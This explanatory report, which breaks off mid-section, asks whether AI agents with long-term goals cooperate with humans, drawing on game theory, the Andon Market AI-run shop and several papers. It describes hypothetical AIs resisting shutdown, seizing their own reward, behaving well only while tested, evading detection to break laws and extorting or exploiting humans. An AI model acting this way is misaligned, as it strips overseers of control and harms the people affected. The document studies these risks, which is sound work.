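# Do AI agents with long-term objectives cooperate with humans?

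## What the question means

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by choosing actions over many steps. If its goal concerns results far in the future, the agent has a reason to treat well anyone those results depend on, but it may also have a reason to remove anyone who could prevent them. Researchers in game theory and AI safety disagree about which reason is stronger. They disagree partly about how agents behave and partly because "long-term" and "cooperate" each have several meanings.

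For example, in April 2026 Andon Labs, a company that puts AI agents in charge of businesses to see how they do, opened a shop in San Francisco called Andon Market, managed by Luna, an agent built on the language model Claude. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, the owners gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit, and Luna advertised the jobs, interviewed applicants and hired the staff. Thirteen days in, a post in Luna's name, Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, said that novelty brings people in only once, so the shop needs quality to bring them back. The shop could overcharge a curious visitor and earn a little more that afternoon, but it needs regulars to last three years. Few regulars had appeared by September. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter who found the shop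 empty on a sunny weekday, with $60,000 of the $100,000 left.

### Reward, return and the discount factor

The vocabulary for Luna's problem comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the consequences of its own actions. At each step the agent acts and receives a number, the reward. For a shop, take a week as the step and the week's profit as the reward. The return is the total reward the agent expects over time, usually with later rewards counted for less. The textbook formula, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it, is

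$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

where $R$ is the reward at each step and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. (Game theorists often write $\delta$ for the same quantity, which Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, calls the most frequent source of confusion between the two literatures.) Each further step into the future multiplies a reward by $\gamma$ once more. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a dollar of profit in the last week of a three-year lease counts for about 21 cents today. At $\gamma = 0.9$ it counts for practically nothing.

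Suppose a regular customer brings in $5 of profit every week, indefinitely, but the shop could swindle this customer out of $60 now and never see them again. Honest trade has a return of $5 + 5\gamma + 5\gamma^2 + \dots$, which adds up to $5/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.9$ that is $50, so the swindle is more profitable. At $\gamma = 0.99$ it is $500, so honest trade is more profitable. The two choices are equal at $\gamma = 11/12$, or about 0.917. Only $\gamma$ differs between these cases, so an agent that chooses honest trade at 0.99 is no kinder than one that chooses the swindle at 0.9.

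The multiplier $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps ahead that matter to the agent. It is 10 steps for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$. This is a rule of thumb, since rewards beyond the horizon still count. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the first ten steps carry about 65% of the total weight. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the horizon more strictly, as the number of steps needed to cover all but a chosen fraction of the weight. If that fraction is 1%, the horizon is 44 steps for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 459 for $\gamma = 0.99$.

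These horizons are measured in steps, so an agent that acts once a minute with $\gamma = 0.99$ has an effective horizon of under two hours. Some objectives have no discounting and end at a fixed date. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a language model runs a simulated vending machine for a year and is scored on its final bank balance, so a loyal customer adds nothing to the score after the year ends.

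The agent's foresight, its ability to predict later rewards, also matters. This is separate from the discount factor $\gamma$, which sets how much those rewards count. An agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ will keep swindling customers if it doesn't know that swindled customers stay away.

### What "long horizon" can mean

In most writing about language-model agents (large language models that act through tools over many steps), "long-horizon" describes the task. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions needed to complete it. Horizon in this sense is a measure of the task's length, not of what the agent values. An agent might take a thousand steps to write a program while being graded after each step and giving no weight to what comes later.

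The phrase "long-term objectives" can also describe a training reward that depends on later results. A developer might reward a coding agent only if the finished program passes its tests, and use that one result to adjust all the choices that led up to it. Late rewards tend to go with long tasks, but short tasks can have them too. For example, an agent can choose a supplier in a single email, and a developer could in principle grade that email by the following year's sales.

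Tasks may get longer while the reward for each action arrives sooner. Chen and colleagues find that a single pass or fail becomes less informative as tasks grow longer, because it doesn't show which steps went wrong, and that researchers respond by scoring individual steps more often. Whether this makes the agent more short-sighted depends on how the grader scores each step. If the score estimates the chance of eventual success, it still reflects the distant result.

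Finally, an agent might have a far-reaching goal of its own, one it would keep pursuing after the task ended and whether or not anyone had asked it to. Most worries about long-term AI agents are about goals like this.

Today's language-model agents take on long tasks; one simulated year of vending takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages. Their training rewards can also come late, because developers can reward the outcome of a whole episode, which is one complete attempt at a task. But an ordinary episode is far shorter than a three-year lease, and the reward doesn't depend on what happens afterwards. Luna's three-year goal came from its owners' instructions, much as a hired manager's would.

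It is unclear whether any of these agents has a long-term goal of its own, and what they write about themselves is weak evidence either way. Luna's post describes building "something that matters to a neighborhood", but a language model trained on human prose can write that with or without a lasting goal. In this report, a long-horizon objective therefore means any goal judged by results far in the future, whether it comes from training, an instruction or the agent itself. A job that only takes a long time doesn't qualify.

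### The donation game, played once

Game theorists use a simple model called the donation game to study the temptation to take an immediate gain. Two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. A player who cooperates gives up $c$, and the other player receives $b$, where $b$ is larger than $c$. A player who defects loses nothing and gives nothing.

Let $b = 3$ and $c = 1$, and let the players be the shop and a local artist who sells through it. The shop can give the artist's work its best shelf, which lowers the shop's payoff by 1 and raises the artist's by 3. The artist can bring in the best pieces instead of the leftovers, which lowers the artist's payoff by 1 and raises the shop's by 3. Each chooses without knowing the other's choice.

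| | Artist cooperates | Artist defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Shop cooperates** | shop 2, artist 2 | shop −1, artist 3 |
| **Shop defects** | shop 3, artist −1 | shop 0, artist 0 |

If the artist cooperates, the shop gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the artist defects, the shop gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Defecting is better by 1 in both cases, because cooperating loses the shop 1 and doesn't change what the artist does. The artist can reason the same way. So both defect and get 0, although each would have got 2 if both had cooperated.

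Learning from experience doesn't remove the problem. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, analysed simple reinforcement learners in this game and found that mutual defection is the only outcome in which each player's action is the best reply to the other's. They also found that learning can settle at a second point, where learners that start out optimistic and rarely experiment keep cooperating most of the time. With $b = 3$ and $c = 1$, this point exists only if the learners pick a random action less than about 42% of the time. Geng and colleagues attribute this cooperation to insufficient exploration, because the learners haven't tried defection often enough to find out that it is still the better action.

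The discount factor matters only when the same players meet again and can respond to what happened last time, because a game played once has no later rounds to discount.

### Exchange, restraint and correction

The shop and the artist would both gain if both cooperated. Cooperation in the strict sense means acting so that both sides do better than if each pursued its immediate gain. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) base the research agenda in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* on much the same idea, improving joint welfare, and deliberately keep it separate from related ideas such as aligned or trustworthy AI. They also warn that some of the capabilities that help an agent cooperate are close to those that help it coerce. For example, knowing what a supplier most needs is as useful for making a threat as for striking a fair deal.

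People also call an agent cooperative when it is strong enough to take something but doesn't. The donation game can't represent this kind of restraint because both players have the same power to hurt each other. Luna's power over its staff is a closer example. In its post, Luna said it could technically fire them but wouldn't do so lightly. In August it fired one for lateness, leaving their post and charging snacks to the shop's card, according to coverage that Slashdot quotes. Restraint matters most when the weaker side has nothing left to offer and no way to retaliate, because exchange then gives the stronger side no reason to cooperate.

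A third behaviour called cooperation is accepting human correction, which AI safety researchers call corrigibility. If the owners decide in month eight to close the shop, a corrigible agent winds the business down, even if all its forecasts show that the shop would have made money. This is closer to obedience than to exchange, since the agent may get nothing in return.

Good conduct in trade is not evidence that an agent will accept correction. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the regular customer in the earlier example is worth $500 to the agent, so swindling them for $60 makes no sense. But the agent also loses that $500, for each such customer, if the owners close the shop. The more a patient agent gains from honest trade, the more it loses from a shutdown. Whether it would act to avoid that loss depends on what else its objective contains and on what it is able to do.

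### Why an agent's return might depend on people

An agent's long-term objective might be human welfare itself, so that its return rises only when people's lives go better. Such an agent has a reason to treat people well even when they are of no use to it. But someone has to define welfare, and the agent might pursue that definition even when the people concerned object.

Luna's goal, by contrast, is profit. People matter to that goal because customers have to come back and staff have to do what a program without a body can't. Luna's post says that its two employees "create warmth in the space" that a kiosk screen couldn't replicate. The goal gives Luna a reason to keep them only as long as that is true, and a better kiosk could make it false.

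The goal might instead be a proxy such as approval, which is a measurable stand-in for what people want. If the owners scored Luna on its star ratings, it could raise them by improving its service, but also by giving free gifts in exchange for reviews or pressuring unhappy customers to keep quiet. Such a rating is a misspecified objective, meaning that it rewards something other than what its designers wanted. The gap may go unnoticed as long as honest service is the easiest way to earn stars.

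On an ordinary day, all three arrangements could produce a shopkeeper who charges fair prices and gives prompt refunds, so an observer who has seen only ordinary days can't tell which arrangement is at work. The arrangements lead to different behavior when people stop being useful, or when the measure can rise without anyone being better off.

There are three main views of how agents with long-term objectives will treat people. One is that long-term objectives make agents cooperative, because an agent that values future returns will protect the relationships that produce them. Another is that they make agents dangerous, because the more an agent stands to gain in the future, the more reason it has to stop humans from switching it off or changing its goal. The third is that the objective itself matters more than how far ahead the agent looks, and that looking further ahead makes an agent with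 a good goal more helpful and an agent with a bad one more harmful.

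## The view that patient agents will cooperate out of self-interest

If the shop and the artist play the donation game only once, each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. But a shop deals with the same artists every week, and an artist who got the worst shelf last week can retaliate by bringing leftovers this week. Economists have long used the prospect of retaliation to explain why selfish people deal honestly, and several writers now apply the same reasoning to AI agents, including ones far stronger than any human.

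### When the game repeats

Suppose the artist never forgives. The artist brings good pieces every week as long as the shop has always given them the best shelf, and brings leftovers forever after the shop's first defection. Game theorists call this strategy the grim trigger. A shop that cooperates every week gets $b - c$ each time, so its return is $(b-c)/(1-\gamma)$. A shop that defects gets $b$ once and nothing afterwards, because from then on both sides defect. Cooperating is at least as good when

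$$\frac{b-c}{1-\gamma} \ge b, \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad \gamma \ge \frac{c}{b}.$$

The ratio $c/b$ is the patience threshold, the discount factor above which cooperating is the better choice. For $b = 3$ and $c = 1$ it is 1/3. At $\gamma = 0.9$, cooperation is worth 20 to the shop and defection 3. At $\gamma = 0.2$, cooperation is worth only 2.5, so the shop defects. The threshold rises with the cost of the favour. If the good shelf cost the shop 2.7 instead of 1, the threshold would be 0.9.

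The same calculation applies to the artist. If both are above the threshold and both play the grim trigger, neither can gain by being the first to defect. Game theorists call such a pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each is a best reply to the other.

The result holds only if the artist finds out about the defection and the relationship is likely to last. If there is a 10% chance each week that the artist leaves town, the shop should multiply next week's reward by $0.9\gamma$ instead of $\gamma$. A shop with $\gamma = 0.99$ then behaves as if its discount factor were 0.891, which is too low for the shelf that costs 2.7.

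Cooperation also fails if both sides know in advance which week will be the last. In that week neither has anything to lose by defecting, so both defect. Nothing they do the week before can change that, so they defect then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier week. A three-year lease with no chance of renewal would be enough to cause this.

### The folk theorem

The general version of this result is the folk theorem. Roughly, when a game repeats indefinitely, sufficiently patient players can sustain any pattern of play that gives each player a higher average payoff than the others could force them down to. In the donation game, a player can force the other down to 0 by always defecting. Full cooperation gives each player 2, so sufficiently patient players can sustain it.

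Patience also makes many worse arrangements possible. Suppose the artist brings good pieces every week but the shop provides the good shelf only two weeks in five. The shop averages 2.6 a week and the artist 0.2. If the artist protests by bringing leftovers, the shop permanently withdraws the shelf and both get 0 from then on. An artist who is patient enough therefore accepts the arrangement, because 0.2 a week is better than 0. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium at any discount factor, since neither side gains by being the only one to cooperate.

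So the theorem removes a reason why patient agents couldn't cooperate, but it doesn't show that they will. It also leaves open which equilibrium they end up in and who gets the larger share. Experiments are needed to find out whether agents that learn by trial and error reach the good equilibria.

### An AI too strong to punish

The artist can hurt the shop, but people may be unable to hurt a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Thompson (2026) asks whether self-interest would still restrain such an AI. Thompson imagines one that gives no weight to human welfare and aims to make paperclips. Making them takes zinc, and humans own the zinc.

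Thompson begins with a world in which governments can still punish the AI, for example by capping its electricity or computing power. The AI would gain most from theft that goes undetected or unpunished, less from honest trade, and least from theft that is punished. It moves first, so it has to predict whether humans would carry out the punishment. They would if punishing the AI harmed them less than the theft did. If a theft does humans 50 units of harm and imposing the sanction would do them 20, the threat is credible and the AI trades. If imposing the sanction would do them 80, humans would let the theft go, and the AI knows this. The argument doesn't depend on patience, because a credible sanction would also work on an AI that cared only about today.

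Next, Thompson considers an AI that is too strong for any government to punish but has equally strong rivals, and lets people move between them. If the AI takes everything, people move their production to a rival that takes less. If it takes only a little, they stay. The AI therefore gives up some zinc now to have more people to take from later. This works only while the rivals compete. If they all agree to take everything, moving doesn't help anyone.

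Thompson then considers a case in which a single dominant AI rules everyone and nobody can leave. The AI still has a reason not to take all that people produce, because people who lose everything have no incentive to produce more than they must. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a secure autocrat has an "encompassing interest" in the country's output, because the more people produce, the more the autocrat can take. Thompson's AI therefore taxes people but leaves them enough to keep them working.

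The arithmetic is the same with rivals and without them. Let $S$ be what the AI gets from taking everything now, $s$ what it gets in each later period after doing so, and $T$ what it gets in every period from taking a moderate share. The moderate share is at least as good when

$$\frac{T}{1-\gamma} \ge S + \frac{\gamma s}{1-\gamma}, \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad \gamma \ge \frac{S-T}{S-s}.$$

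With $S = 100$, $T = 40$ and $s = 10$, the threshold is 60/90, or 2/3, where both plans are worth 120. At $\gamma = 0.9$, taxing is worth 400 and plunder 190. At $\gamma = 0.5$, taxing is worth 80 and plunder 110.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to clear this threshold easily, because a program that can back itself up has no natural lifespan and most of its existence lies in the future. But a long life doesn't by itself give an agent a high discount factor. It makes the agent more likely to survive to collect later rewards, but the agent's objective determines how much those rewards count. An immortal agent with $\gamma = 0.5$ would still plunder. The formula also implies that trying to make a powerful AI safer by making it short-sighted would turn it from a tax collector into a plunderer in this model.

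In Thompson's last case, the AI has no long-term stake and gets only one chance to take from people. Humans move first. If they produced a large surplus, the AI would steal it, so they produce only enough to live on and offer to make more if the AI pays in advance. The AI can steal what little there is, walk away, or pay now and wait for delivery. Suppose the zinc it would buy is worth 50 on delivery and walking away is worth 30. The AI pays in advance if 50, discounted for the wait, is at least 30, which requires a discount factor of 0.6 or more for that wait. The AI therefore needs some patience even without a lasting relationship.

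The paper's own payoffs don't support Thompson's description of human welfare as getting worse from each case to the next. Humans who sell on credit get their best possible outcome, full trade, while the monopolist's subjects lose something in every period. The sellers are protected because the AI can't take zinc that doesn't exist yet. If it could force people to produce, the sellers would lose that protection and be in the same position as the monopolist's subjects.

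### Taxation and slavery

The monopolist is the hardest case for the view that patience produces cooperation, because the patient AI in it never trades. Thompson assumes that trade gives the AI less per period than anything else it could do, since it has to hand over something in return. If trade is worth 5 a period and taxing 40, then trade returns 500 and taxing 4,000 at $\gamma = 0.99$, compared with 10 and 80 at $\gamma = 0.5$. Taxing is worth eight times as much at every discount factor, because both streams are multiplied by the same $1/(1-\gamma)$.

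Patience can make an agent prefer a steady income to a single large gain, but it can't make the agent prefer a smaller steady income to a larger one. An AI that does better by taking from people than by paying them will therefore keep taking for as long as that stays true. A patient AI also won't necessarily tax people lightly. If people's output falls in proportion to the tax rate, reaching zero when the AI takes everything, the most lucrative rate is 50%, and an extremely patient AI would charge that rate.

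Thompson may be wrong to put trade last, because people who keep what they earn may work harder and invent more. In the credit case, Thompson ranks trade second, behind only the theft of a full surplus. Thompson also points out that rulers have sometimes limited their own power to encourage their subjects to invest, and that an AI might commit itself to a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share for the same reason. The AI would stop making concessions once it stood to lose more from the next one than it would gain.

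Thompson extends this logic to slavery. An AI that enslaved humans would be "a rational slave-owner rather than a rational autocrat". If patient, it would provide food, healthcare and education wherever these raised the value it could extract, and it would avoid torture insofar as torture lowers output. Thompson rightly presents this as some protection against gratuitous cruelty. But the argument offers little reassurance, because an arrangement can leave both sides better off than plunder would and still be one that nobody would accept if they had any alternative.

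### Contracts and the threat of attack

An AI will trade for what it wants only if someone can enforce the agreement. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, law professor Salib and philosopher Goldstein (2026) argue that the law could enforce such agreements if we changed it before AIs became too strong. They consider AIs of roughly human-level ability whose goals differ somewhat from ours. Such an AI would have some chance of winning a conflict with humanity and a real chance of losing it.

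Under current law the AI is its owner's property. An AI whose goals overlap 40% with its owner's is worth much less than a replacement whose goals overlap 80%, so the owner has good reason to switch it off. The AI has reason to prevent this, and since police and governments would side with the owner, it has reason to act against them too. Salib and Goldstein use "attack" for any attempt to stop the other side from pursuing its goals, including a shutdown, and "ignore" for leaving the other side alone. They give these illustrative payoffs:

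| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, as is the donation game. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer to leave each other alone. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects to be shut down and has nothing more to lose.

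One remedy would be to give AIs protection against the worst treatment, such as a right not to be deleted. Humans could still make them work almost entirely for human ends. Salib and Goldstein model this by making exploitation less harsh:

| | Humans exploit | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI obeys** | AI 1,500, humans 3,500 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

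Now humans exploit and the AI obeys, since 1,500 is better than 1,000. But this arrangement is fragile, because the AI needs more than 1,000 to obey and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer it to leaving the AI alone. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there wouldn't be enough for both. The AI would also have reason to doubt the promise, because every improvement in its treatment lowers the humans' payoff, so they could gain by breaking it.

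Salib and Goldstein therefore propose the rights that corporations already have: to make contracts, own property and sue over damage. They show what a contract changes with a simple sale:

| | Without a contract | With a contract |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer pays, seller delivers** | buyer 3, seller 3 | buyer 3, seller 3 |
| **Seller delivers, buyer doesn't pay** | buyer 5, seller 0 | buyer 2, seller 2 |
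| **Buyer pays, seller doesn't deliver** | buyer 0, seller 5 | buyer 2, seller 2 |
| **Neither performs** | buyer 1, seller 1 | buyer 1, seller 1 |

Without a contract this is another prisoner's dilemma. With one, the wronged side can sue, and keeping the bargain is better for each side even if they never meet again. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing power to use as it liked. A contract not to attack wouldn't work, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. What keeps the peace is the value of all the ordinary deals that an attack would end:

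| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI trades** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | more than 5,000 each |

At 3 per deal, the total value of trade passes 5,000 after 1,667 deals. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, noting only that it would raise the number of deals required, but discounting also puts an upper limit on that total. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, an endless series of deals worth 3 each has a return of $3/(1-\gamma)$, which exceeds 5,000 only if $\gamma$ is above 0.9994. If $\gamma$ is 0.999, the total never passes 3,000.

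The requirement may be easier to meet if an agent makes deals often. An effective horizon of 1,667 deals is 32 years at one deal a week but only 28 hours at one a minute, and Salib and Goldstein imagine billions of agreements. But small deals add up to less than large ones, so a fast trader that earned a thousandth as much per deal would need a horizon a thousand times longer.

The model also makes peace look easier than it is by assuming that an attack leaves the attacker with 5,000 in total, replacing everything it has earned so far. An AI that had already earned 6,000 would therefore lose by attacking. Normally, an attacker would keep its past profits, so the AI would compare the 5,000 with its future deals alone. Peace would last only if the AI valued those deals at more than 5,000 every time it considered attacking. Salib and Goldstein do acknowledge that peace depends on there being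 no known last deal.

Mutual attack also remains an equilibrium. If the AI expects humans to attack, attacking gets it 1,000 and trading gets it nothing. The more lasting trade is worth, the more likely a human attack has to be before attacking first is the AI's better choice. The threshold is a 9% chance if trade is worth 5,100 and an 83% chance if it is worth 10,000. Salib and Goldstein want humans to grant the rights early, while AIs are still weak enough to exploit, because giving up the profit from exploiting them would be evidence that humans intend to keep the agreement.

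*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) sets out three conditions for stable cooperation between humans and AIs and finds that current development meets none of them. Developers can't read what their systems value, the systems have no reason to believe that humans are looking after their welfare, and the systems have no recourse if humans break an agreement.

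Salib and Goldstein cite research on people as evidence that trade reduces violence. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 literature review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. This is decent evidence about people but much weaker evidence about AIs, because people have similar abilities to one another and can't copy themselves.

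Rights could also make things worse. An AI that owns property can save, and use its savings to buy weapons, influence or more computing power. Salib and Goldstein suggest making the rights conditional, so that an AI would lose them if it improved itself without human oversight. They also argue that at worst the rights would delay a conflict that was coming anyway, though they accept that the delay could make it deadlier. They conclude that the conflict was coming anyway because they treat the starting point as a prisoner's dilemma. They acknowledge that other games could describe it, and in some of those games humans and AIs could live in peace without new rights.

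### Lawful trade and theft

Matthew Barnett of Mechanize, a startup that builds training environments for language models, reaches a similar conclusion without a formal model. Barnett's *Consider granting AIs freedom* also uses the example of an AI that wants paperclips, but gives it roughly human abilities. If the AI steals, it risks imprisonment or deactivation, and it can't make paperclips once deactivated. If the law lets it own property and trade, it can buy or manufacture paperclips openly. Barnett thinks that most AIs with goals unlike ours would find lawful trade the better way to get what they want. The exceptions would be AIs that valued theft or harm for its own sake.

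A more patient AI has more to lose from being deactivated. Suppose an AI earns 10 a week by lawful trade. With a weekly discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, its future income is worth 1,000, so a theft that carries a 10% risk of deactivation is worth trying only if it brings in more than 100. At $\gamma = 0.9$, its future income is worth 100, and the theft has to bring in only more than 10. Legal rights matter because an AI whose owner could delete it next week has little future income to lose.

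But the expected loss from stealing also depends on the risk of getting caught. If that risk falls to one in a thousand, even the patient AI should steal anything worth more than 1. A commenter's main objection to Barnett is that, whatever the laws are, an AI with no concern for people will look for ways to break them undetected. The commenter's example is an AI that would double its expected wealth by secretly releasing a pandemic, even after accounting for a 40% chance of discovery. Patience may make this problem worse, since a patient AI can wait years for a low-risk opportunity.

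Barnett answers that people have varied values too and mostly live in peace, because institutions have evolved to make cheating unprofitable. The commenter thinks this overstates the role of institutions, and that most police officers and judges refuse bribes because nearly everyone wants the approval of people they respect. On this view, a society of AIs without that motive would have to protect itself from its own enforcers. The disagreement is partly about human psychology, and neither side offers data that would settle it.

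Barnett also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argued in 1995 that some deal would nearly always have been better for both sides than war, so when rational opponents fight, it is because bargaining failed. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, war destroys 20% of everything and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can therefore expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any deal that gives each of them more than 40%.

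The terms change with the balance of power. If the AI has a 90% chance of winning, it can expect 72% from fighting and humans only 8%. Both sides still prefer a deal to war, but the deal would leave humans with between 8% and 28%. The commenter calls this extortion and expects the terms to get worse as AIs grow stronger, until humans are offered nothing but a painless death. Barnett concedes that extortion could happen but expects AIs to create so much wealth that humans would still be better off than if AIs had never existed. Barnett admits to not having fully defended this claim.

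In the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi argues that AIs that had come to rely on property rights would refuse to join a pact to take everything humans own while leaving one another's property alone, because robbing humans would undermine the whole system. Barnett adds that today's AIs will become obsolete themselves, so they have an interest in a norm against robbing the weak.

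The historical evidence for this argument is mixed. Salib and Goldstein quote an account of the Portuguese Inquisition, which confiscated the property of wealthy merchants of Jewish descent. Foreign merchants became reluctant to do business in Portugal because they couldn't recover a loan once the borrower was in prison. Robbing a minority damaged trade for everyone, as Assadi would predict, but the Inquisition continued anyway.

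All these arguments also assume that humans will still have something an AI would rather trade for than take or do without. *agi and war* argues that trade beats conquest today largely because people are the most valuable thing a conqueror could capture and are hard to control, and that advanced AI would change this.

### Trade without obedience

The view is best supported for exchange, one of the three kinds of behaviour that people call cooperation. A patient agent will deal honestly with partners who can punish it or withhold something it can't seize. The artist can bring leftovers, a government can impose fines, and Thompson's zinc producers can stop producing. If a court enforces each bargain, even an impatient agent has reason to keep its word in ordinary deals. It then needs patience only to resist the larger temptation to attack.

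The argument supports restraint only to the extent that restraint benefits the agent. Thompson's monopolist leaves people enough to keep them productive, so it has no reason to leave anything to those who can't work. A parent or a decent government, by contrast, gives the most to the people who produce the least.

The argument from self-interest doesn't support accepting correction. Salib and Goldstein would keep some human control. They would fine AIs that break the rules and require AIs to disclose how they use their computing power. An AI might accept a fine to stay in business, as companies do. But it would have no such reason to accept a permanent shutdown, because it would have no later business to protect by complying.

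## The view that long horizons lead agents to resist human control

A permanent shutdown would end all of a shop's future profit, so an AI agent managing the shop would lose more from a shutdown if its goal extended further into the future. Some AI researchers think this loss outweighs anything an agent with a long-term goal could gain from honest trade. They expect such an agent, if sufficiently capable, to take control away from people if it gets the chance.

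### Taking humans out of the loop

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, an article in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that long horizons lead "long-term planning agents" to resist human control. In an interview with Cohen, Jakub Kraus of the Center for AI Policy gave the article's definition of such an agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan to another when it expects that plan to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. The main example is a reinforcement learning agent trained to maximise its reward over a long period.

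Suppose a developer trains such an agent to run an online shop, with money as the reward. Selling things earns the agent reward only because the developer's system pays out for sales. If the agent could take over that system, it could pay itself the maximum at every step without selling anything. The main remaining threat would be people, who could cut off the reward or switch the agent off. So an agent that maximises long-run reward, and knows that people may withhold it, gains by preventing them from intervening. Cohen adds that the risk of interruption never falls to zero, so the agent could always use more resources to guard against it.

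If this is right, most of the economic reasons for cooperation stop applying. Thompson's AI has a reason to cooperate because it needs zinc, which humans can stop producing, but an agent that sets its own reward needs nothing from people except whatever keeps it running.

Cohen says this conclusion holds only for some agents. The agent must be at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about the world, and it must gather information whenever the benefits outweigh the downsides. It must not be able to rule out in advance that tampering with its reward would benefit it, and trying it must not have large downsides. A takeover must also be possible.

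The assumption about tampering is the most disputed. *Existential risks from AI?* (2024), a blog post replying to the *Science* article, objects that reinforcement learning doesn't require an agent to value reward. It works just as well if rewards only make the behaviour that led to them more likely. *Reward is not the optimization target* develops this objection, arguing that an agent that has never thought about seizing its reward has never had such thoughts reinforced, so it has no reason to start. The essay also argues that if every learner had to end up with the policy that earns the most reward, a person's own learning algorithm could force them to become a drug addict. Mathematicians have proved that some learning algorithms do end up with that policy, but only under certain conditions.

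This is a good objection to the claim that a trained agent will want to control its own reward signal. It is a weaker objection to Cohen and colleagues' wider claim that long-term planning agents in general have an incentive to thwart human control. An agent that has learned to care about the shop's profits, and never thinks about reward, still loses those profits if the owners close the shop.

### A ban, and some alternatives

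Testing agents before release may be unreliable or unsafe. An agent that recognises a test has good reason to behave well until it ends, and a test realistic enough to fool the agent might give it a real opportunity to escape. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that tricking agents might work for years, and produce hundreds of papers, before failing on the first agent able to see through the trick.

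Cohen and colleagues therefore propose that "developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable" long-term planning agents, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. The proposal includes mandatory reporting and production controls. Since nobody can directly measure whether an agent could escape, they suggest listing dangerous capabilities and estimating the computing power needed to produce them. Systems that purely imitate humans would be exempt. They accept that such a law would also stop some harmless agents, and would relax it once researchers could tell which were safe. *Position: AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (2025) instead proposes regulating agents based on what they do on their own.

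Another option is to shorten the agent's horizon. In Cohen's Boxed Myopic AI design, an agent works with a person in a sealed room and tries to maximize only its reward during the current episode. To leave, the person presses a button that ends the episode before the door opens. The agent may accurately predict how its advice will change the outside world, but those changes can't affect its reward.

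In Thompson's model, by contrast, making a powerful AI short-sighted leads it to plunder people instead of taxing them. The two results are compatible because Thompson's AI can seize everything immediately, while the boxed agent can't reach anything outside the room until it has stopped receiving reward. A short horizon makes an agent safer only if the agent can't gain much by harming people within that horizon.

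The box would also make the agent less useful, since it couldn't deal with customers or suppliers in real time. In a talk in March 2026, Cohen said that shortening horizons, imitating humans and making agents more pessimistic all appear to reduce what a system can do. Companies that accepted these limits could lose out to competitors that didn't, so Cohen thinks international coordination will be necessary.

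In 2025, Bengio (one of Cohen's co-authors) and other researchers proposed a non-agentic "Scientist AI" that would form hypotheses about the world and use them to estimate how likely an answer is to be correct. It would have no lasting goals, so it would have no reason to resist being shut down. However, anyone could turn such a system into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would work best and then taking that action. Bengio and his colleagues also argued that people can negotiate with a self-preserving AI only while there is a balance of power.

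### Keeping options open

The case so far depends on what a particular kind of agent would want. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked instead what agents would do under a wide range of goals. They used Markov decision processes, which consist of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state. An optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that gives the highest possible return.

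Turner and colleagues define the power an agent has in a state as its ability to achieve many different goals from there:

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $V^*_R$ is the best return available from state $s$ under the reward function $R$, and the average is over many possible reward functions. Subtracting $R(s)$ excludes the reward for already being in the state, and the factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A permanent shutdown then has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

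A simple example shows how this bears on shutdown. An agent can either close a shop for good or refit it and then sell books, plants or candles indefinitely. Each of the five states (closed, refitting, books, plants and candles) has a different reward, and the example covers every possible way of assigning those rewards to the states. An extremely patient agent ignores the refit, which lasts only one step, and chooses whichever of the four lasting states has the highest reward. That is the closed shop in a quarter of the assignments, so the agent stays open in the other three quarters. An agent with $\gamma = 0$ compares only the rewards for closing and refitting, because it looks just one step ahead, and it closes in half of the assignments.

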